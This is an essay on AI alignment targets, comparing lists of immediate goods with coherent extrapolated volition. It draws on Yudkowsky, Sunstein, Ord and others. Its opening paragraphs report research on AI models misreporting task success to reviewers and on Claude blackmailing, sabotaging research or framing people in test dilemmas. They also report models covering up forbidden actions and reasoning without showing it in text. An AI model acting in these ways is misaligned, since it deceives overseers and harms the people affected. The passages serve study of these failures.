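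Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a less obvious failure, in which AIs sometimes write reports that convince reviewers a task was achieved when it wasn't. Occasionally this works even when the reviewer has been told to look for that kind of cheating. The reviewers' ratings can then be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, as the health score was in the worked example. None of these systems searches nearly as hard as the AIs in Yudkowsky's stories, so they are evidence about the gap between score and value, but much weaker evidence about total loss.

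Yudkowsky also predicted that, because value has no simple core, an AI trained to behave well on problems A, B and C may do the wrong thing on a very different problem D. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put Claude Sonnet 4 into fictional dilemmas where it had a strong goal and could reach it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases.

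The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the test, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, a result Yudkowsky would have expected.

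Kutasov and colleagues found that training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own carried over better. This did as well on the test as direct training that used 28 times as much data, and the model also did better on an older version of the company's broad alignment audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The result counts against a strong reading of Yudkowsky's prediction, since lessons from conversations changed what the model did when it acted for itself. But both the dilemmas and the audits are far less strange than the situations he had in mind.

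Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution, together with stories of well-behaved AIs, also reduced misbehaviour, and that the gains lasted through later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from an experiment with documents about aligned and misaligned AIs. The effects of the misaligned documents mostly disappeared after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and independent work, models trained on the two kinds of document scored about the same. The experiments used different models and documents, so their results don't flatly contradict each other, but they make it risky to assume that a model trained on documents about good values will act on them.

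It is also getting harder to tell what a model is aiming at from its written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists attacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, among the unwanted behaviour of Claude and other AIs. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team has therefore shifted towards inspecting models' internal activity directly, partly to catch misaligned aims that never appear in the text.

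## When it may be right to stop at an agreed list

Even if researchers could read an AI's aims directly, people would still have to decide which results count as a success. Yudkowsky's third claim is that a list of immediate goods might be a reasonable answer under either of two conditions. The argument for requiring special conditions comes from coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the standard he prefers.

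### What people would want if they knew more

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of a friend who asks you to bring them orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade, guess that your friend would ask for it if they knew, and bring that instead. You have extrapolated their volition by imagining what they would want with better information.

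Yudkowsky's three directions of extrapolation are having more knowledge, hearing more arguments, and knowing yourself better and, to some degree, having more self-control. In the lemonade example, more knowledge only changes how someone gets a drink, but arguments and self-knowledge can change what a person wants. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes might believe the motive is pure kindness, then see a printout of their emotions and find mostly bitterness towards people who wear such shoes.

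CEV extrapolates the wishes of everyone now alive and has the AI act only where the results agree. The AI would prevent people from being turned into paperclips, since nearly everyone would presumably still object to that, but it would leave pizza toppings alone because people would probably still differ about them.

Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggests that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one of 60%. He also wanted it to be easier to stop the AI than to urge it on. For example, if our distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.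 Before the paper was finished, he had begun to doubt whether such rules belonged in the AI's starting design.

### The ancient Greeks' list

In one thought experiment, the ancient Greeks build a superintelligence and tell it to optimize for glorious deaths in battle. It would have succeeded by their own list of values. We have no particular reason to think ours is the first list without an item that later generations would reject. Yudkowsky suggests that we might one day be horrified by practices such as keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

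Letting the AI's values drift wouldn't have solved the Greeks' problem, since a change need not be an improvement. Asking it to predict what people will believe in a thousand years wouldn't have worked either, because the AI's own actions would affect the answer, and by then people might have accidentally made themselves blissful while modifying their brains. CEV tries to define what counts as an improvement in values without specifying the final values. A Greek who couldn't imagine our morals might still accept that a belief has changed for the better if it changed because someone learned new facts.

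The example is about goals written into a machine, but immediate goods is a standard for judging one, and people can revise a standard. If the Greeks had used their list to judge an AI that did one limited job at a time, their descendants could have discarded it. A mistake in the list becomes permanent when the AI does something irreversible that is good according to the list, or when builders trust the list enough to hand over control. So a defender of immediate goods needs a reason to think the list will remain right, or a reason to keep the AI from using it to determine the future permanently.

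### Agreeing on freedom without agreeing why

Yudkowsky's first condition is that people agree much more on the goods than on what makes them good. He imagines twenty sponsors of an AI project who all favour freedom for entirely different reasons, and who would still disagree about the reasons however long they debated. In that case, it might make sense to judge the AI by how much freedom it creates, with freedom judged intuitively. But if the sponsors would eventually settle on one reason, that reason would be a better standard than freedom.

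The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has studied agreements like this in the courts, and in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) he calls them "incompletely theorized". People can agree to protect an endangered species for different reasons. They may feel they owe something to nature, think the species keeps an ecosystem stable, or think it might yield a medicine. The paper opens with a passage from John Stuart Mill, who thought people agree on "secondary ends" far more than on their ultimate standard. Mill's nineteenth-century view is close to Yudkowsky's first condition.

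One of Sunstein's cases is the United States Sentencing Commission. Its seven members disagreed about which crimes were worst, and nobody had the evidence to set sentences by how well they deterred crime. So the commission gave up on a general theory and based its guidelines mainly on average past sentences. Sunstein thinks such agreements let people live together and leave room for moral change. They also make losing easier to accept, because the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". A sponsor whose whole philosophy of freedom had been rejected might well leave the project.

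Sunstein distinguishes agreement on a particular result from agreement on a principle, and "freedom is good" is a principle. For example, he notes that people who all believe in liberty disagree about whether employers must provide health care.

Suppose the sponsors' AI can either abolish most business regulation or guarantee everyone an income, so that nobody has to take a bad job. A sponsor who dislikes government interference will see more freedom in the first plan, and one who cares about having real options will see more in the second. To choose, they have to go back to their reasons, and they disagree about those. Their intuitions are unlikely to settle the choice, because those intuitions probably reflect the same reasons.

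The agreement holds in narrower cases. All twenty might accept that nobody should go to prison for criticizing the government, whether they care about dignity, exposing official mistakes or keeping the peace. Agreement on "a cure for cancer" is probably even more secure. The sponsors would do better with a list of particular freedoms than with the word "freedom".

Vague agreement can be useful. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) holds that shared formulas such as "freedom of speech" are crucial for making a constitution, as is agreement on particular practices for living under one. But someone has to decide what the formulas mean, and he notes in his lectures that much of this work falls to people who never made the original agreement. In an AI project, the AI could end up doing this work.

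Even narrow agreements may not hold in strange cases. In his essays on control and advanced AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on why moral systems agree that stealing from the poor is wrong. Alexander's explanation is that people built all of these systems to fit ordinary cases like that one. Taken to extremes, the systems diverge, and following one would lead to a universe of drugged rats while following another would have us singing hymns forever. Similarly, twenty sponsors who agree about prison may have no shared view on whether people may edit out their own wish to be free. The first condition is therefore most plausible for an AI that leaves the world fairly recognizable.

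Agreement doesn't make a thing good. Sunstein points out that a ban on work for people under twenty would be unjust even if everyone agreed on what it meant. The Sentencing Commission may have copied old prejudices when it copied old sentences.

### Agreeing on a method instead

CEV's supporters seek agreement on a method instead. Arbital gives the example of two honest scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron, one putting it at 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other at 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither wants an AI programmed with the other's number, and a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ would satisfy neither of them. But both could accept an AI that works out the mass from the evidence. Likewise, the sponsors might accept an AI that works out what they would all want on reflection.

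It is easier to agree on a method before anyone has seen its result. If the Greeks looked at their extrapolated wishes and found no glorious deaths, they would be tempted to override the result, but if they refused to look, they might miss a fatal bug. An agreement on method can collapse when the results come in, much as an agreement on freedom can collapse when someone has to choose between freedoms. Scientists also have long experience of experiments settling disputes, whereas nobody has ever run an extrapolation.

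Someone must also choose whose wishes count. Yudkowsky would include everyone alive and weight them equally. He reasons that if animals or the dead deserve a say, the living can grant it on reflection. A commenter replies that others could equally argue for weighting people by their present influence, or for including everyone who has ever lived. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, which would give them a reason not to cooperate.

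Yudkowsky also worries about the opposite case, in which 90% of humanity would happily own artificial people as slaves, even on reflection. He suggests extrapolating the wishes of the project's contributors separately and letting the result veto everyone else's. After a veto, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would have them ignore everyone else if they had the power. After a second veto, it would shut down. This would give the contributors extra power, which CEV was partly meant to avoid.

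The extrapolated wishes may also fail to agree, and Yudkowsky never assumed that they would agree everywhere. On LessWrong's topic page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he explains that "coherent" refers to the parts of those wishes that the AI should act on. If nothing cohered, he would suspect that the definition was wrong, because surely one could at least help people by feeding the hungry. But he warns against trying a dozen definitions until one produces coherence, since that definition would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

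Carlsmith calls strong convergence a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Classical utilitarians want the most happiness, and negative utilitarians want the least suffering. Despite everything they share, he thinks that with enough power one group would seek bliss and the other nothingness. If he is right, people may agree on little beyond not starving and not being destroyed. An AI following a CEV limited to those points would act much like one serving a short list of immediate goods, except that people would still endorse the items after reflection.

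When wishes conflict, the outcome depends on the bargaining rule. Bostrom proposed a parliamentary model, in which a minority can use its limited influence on the issues it cares about most. Vegans, for example, wouldn't need a majority to protect animals. In a note added to the CEV entry in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to the original version of this model, in which each participant's fallback is a random chance of becoming dictator.

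Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If all the others would choose heaven, the fallback is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to an ordinary participant. That is slightly worse than nothing, so the 1% can demand the entire future in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky calls this more than enough reason to reject the rule. He adds that anyone who wouldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. The objection defeats one bargaining rule, and other rules may escape it, but whoever builds CEV has to pick one.

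He considers CEV far too hard for a first project anyway, because the AI would pursue an open-ended mission on its own and even "know more" is a complicated idea to teach a machine. He advises first building a Task AGI, which Bostrom calls a genie, and using it to escape the immediate danger. Everyone could agree beforehand to attempt CEV next.

### Leaving the long term to people

For a while, people following Yudkowsky's advice would ask an AI only for near-term results. His second condition for stopping at immediate goods would make this a matter of principle. Perhaps humanity ought to do its own thinking about the distant future, or at least reach it through its own decisions. If so, it would be wrong for an AI to optimize anything beyond immediate goods.

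The two positions look alike in practice. In a discussion under Arbital's entry on Task AGI, one participant says that forecasting a million years ahead is "up to the humans". But the case for a Task AGI is mainly about safety, so it would disappear if someone proved that a CEV machine was safe. A person who held the second condition would still object to switching the machine on.

Yudkowsky comes closer to a moral reason in his essay *Free to Optimize*, which dates from no later than January 2009. Suppose an AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000, predicts that you will earn $999,750, and gives you $250. Although you earn nearly all the money yourself, your choices make no difference to whether you reach $1,000,000, because the AI would have given you the full amount if you had been going to slack off. An AI that gave everyone $1,000,000 and then left would help you more and control you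 less, because every dollar you earned would add to what you had.

He concludes that people may want to actually steer their own lives, not merely feel that they do. The best help he could think of was a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to use for their own purposes, and with no "meddling gods". In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he pictures a superintelligence that sets up such rules and fades into the background.

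This supports only part of the second condition. An AI that rewrites the rules everyone lives under would shape the long term more than any cancer cure. The essay also exempts the cure, since Yudkowsky wouldn't care whether he or the AI found it. An extrapolation would also take into account people's wish to steer their own lives. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky guessed that CEV would choose a few understandable background rules over managing the details of people's lives.

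The philosopher Toby Ord would also leave the big decisions to people. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and a review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarizes his strategy as reducing that danger first. Humanity would then enter a "Long Reflection" to work out what the best future would be. People would have time to consider "what we truly desire", as Ord writes in a passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*. An AI that helped them reach safety would deliver an immediate good, but Ord wants safety largely for the sake of what comes afterwards.

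Near-term choices also shape the long term, so any plan to keep the two apart has a problem. For example, an AI might be able to cure cancer with either a cheap pill or implants that one company must monitor for life. Both cures satisfy the list, but they could lead to very different societies. If the AI ignores the difference, the cure it picks will still have long-term effects, but nobody will have chosen them. The AI could instead describe the large effects it expects and let people decide, as some designs for a Task AGI require, although it would still influence the decision by choosing which effects to mention.

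Even the safety that Ord puts first might require worldwide surveillance that would make free reflection impossible. In *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk* (2025), Jordan Arel warned that an event may soon fix the future's course, leaving little time to reflect.

Human deliberation may be too slow. In the Task AGI discussion, another participant objects that a machine that relied on people for every medium-term decision would quickly become impractical, especially once those people needed AI advice to decide. Commenters under *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* disagree about Ord's version. One finds it "utterly impractical" unless people change a great deal. Another replies that later generations might see launching a superintelligence with the values of 2025 as an existential catastrophe, which is the same worry as the one about the Greeks.

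### Later defenders

Nobody seems to have explicitly defended immediate goods on either ground since Yudkowsky wrote his entry, though several people have proposed something similar for other reasons.

The closest argument for stopping at an agreed list comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An ambitious AI would learn your preferences about the far future so well that it could carry on without you, while a narrow one would learn, for example, that you want an appointment on Tuesday and don't want to inconvenience anyone. Christiano thinks researchers have been too quick to dismiss the narrow kind. It could also learn aims such as "remaining in effective control" of your AI systems and understanding better what you want. People might then use its help to make very sophisticated plans of their own.

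This proposal covers what an AI should learn but leaves open how people should judge the outcome. When Christiano does suggest a definition of value, it is what a person would approve of after extensive deliberation, which is much closer to CEV than to a quick list. He also grants that it isn't clear whether anything less than the ambitious approach can solve the whole problem.

More recent work is mostly about finding a better way to reflect or a different foundation. In December 2025, Roger Dearnaley proposed grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology as an alternative to CEV, and LessWrong's topic page on CEV, last edited in April 2026, lists his proposal.

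MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, is also reluctant to let anyone decide the long-term future now, and says that committing to a particular vision today "would be a great mistake". He wants society to aim for "viatopia", a condition in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions after careful thought. But he values these near-term goods for the futures they keep possible. This is because he thinks, as in his essay with Moorhouse, that a world with everything people now ask for could still fall far short of the best one.
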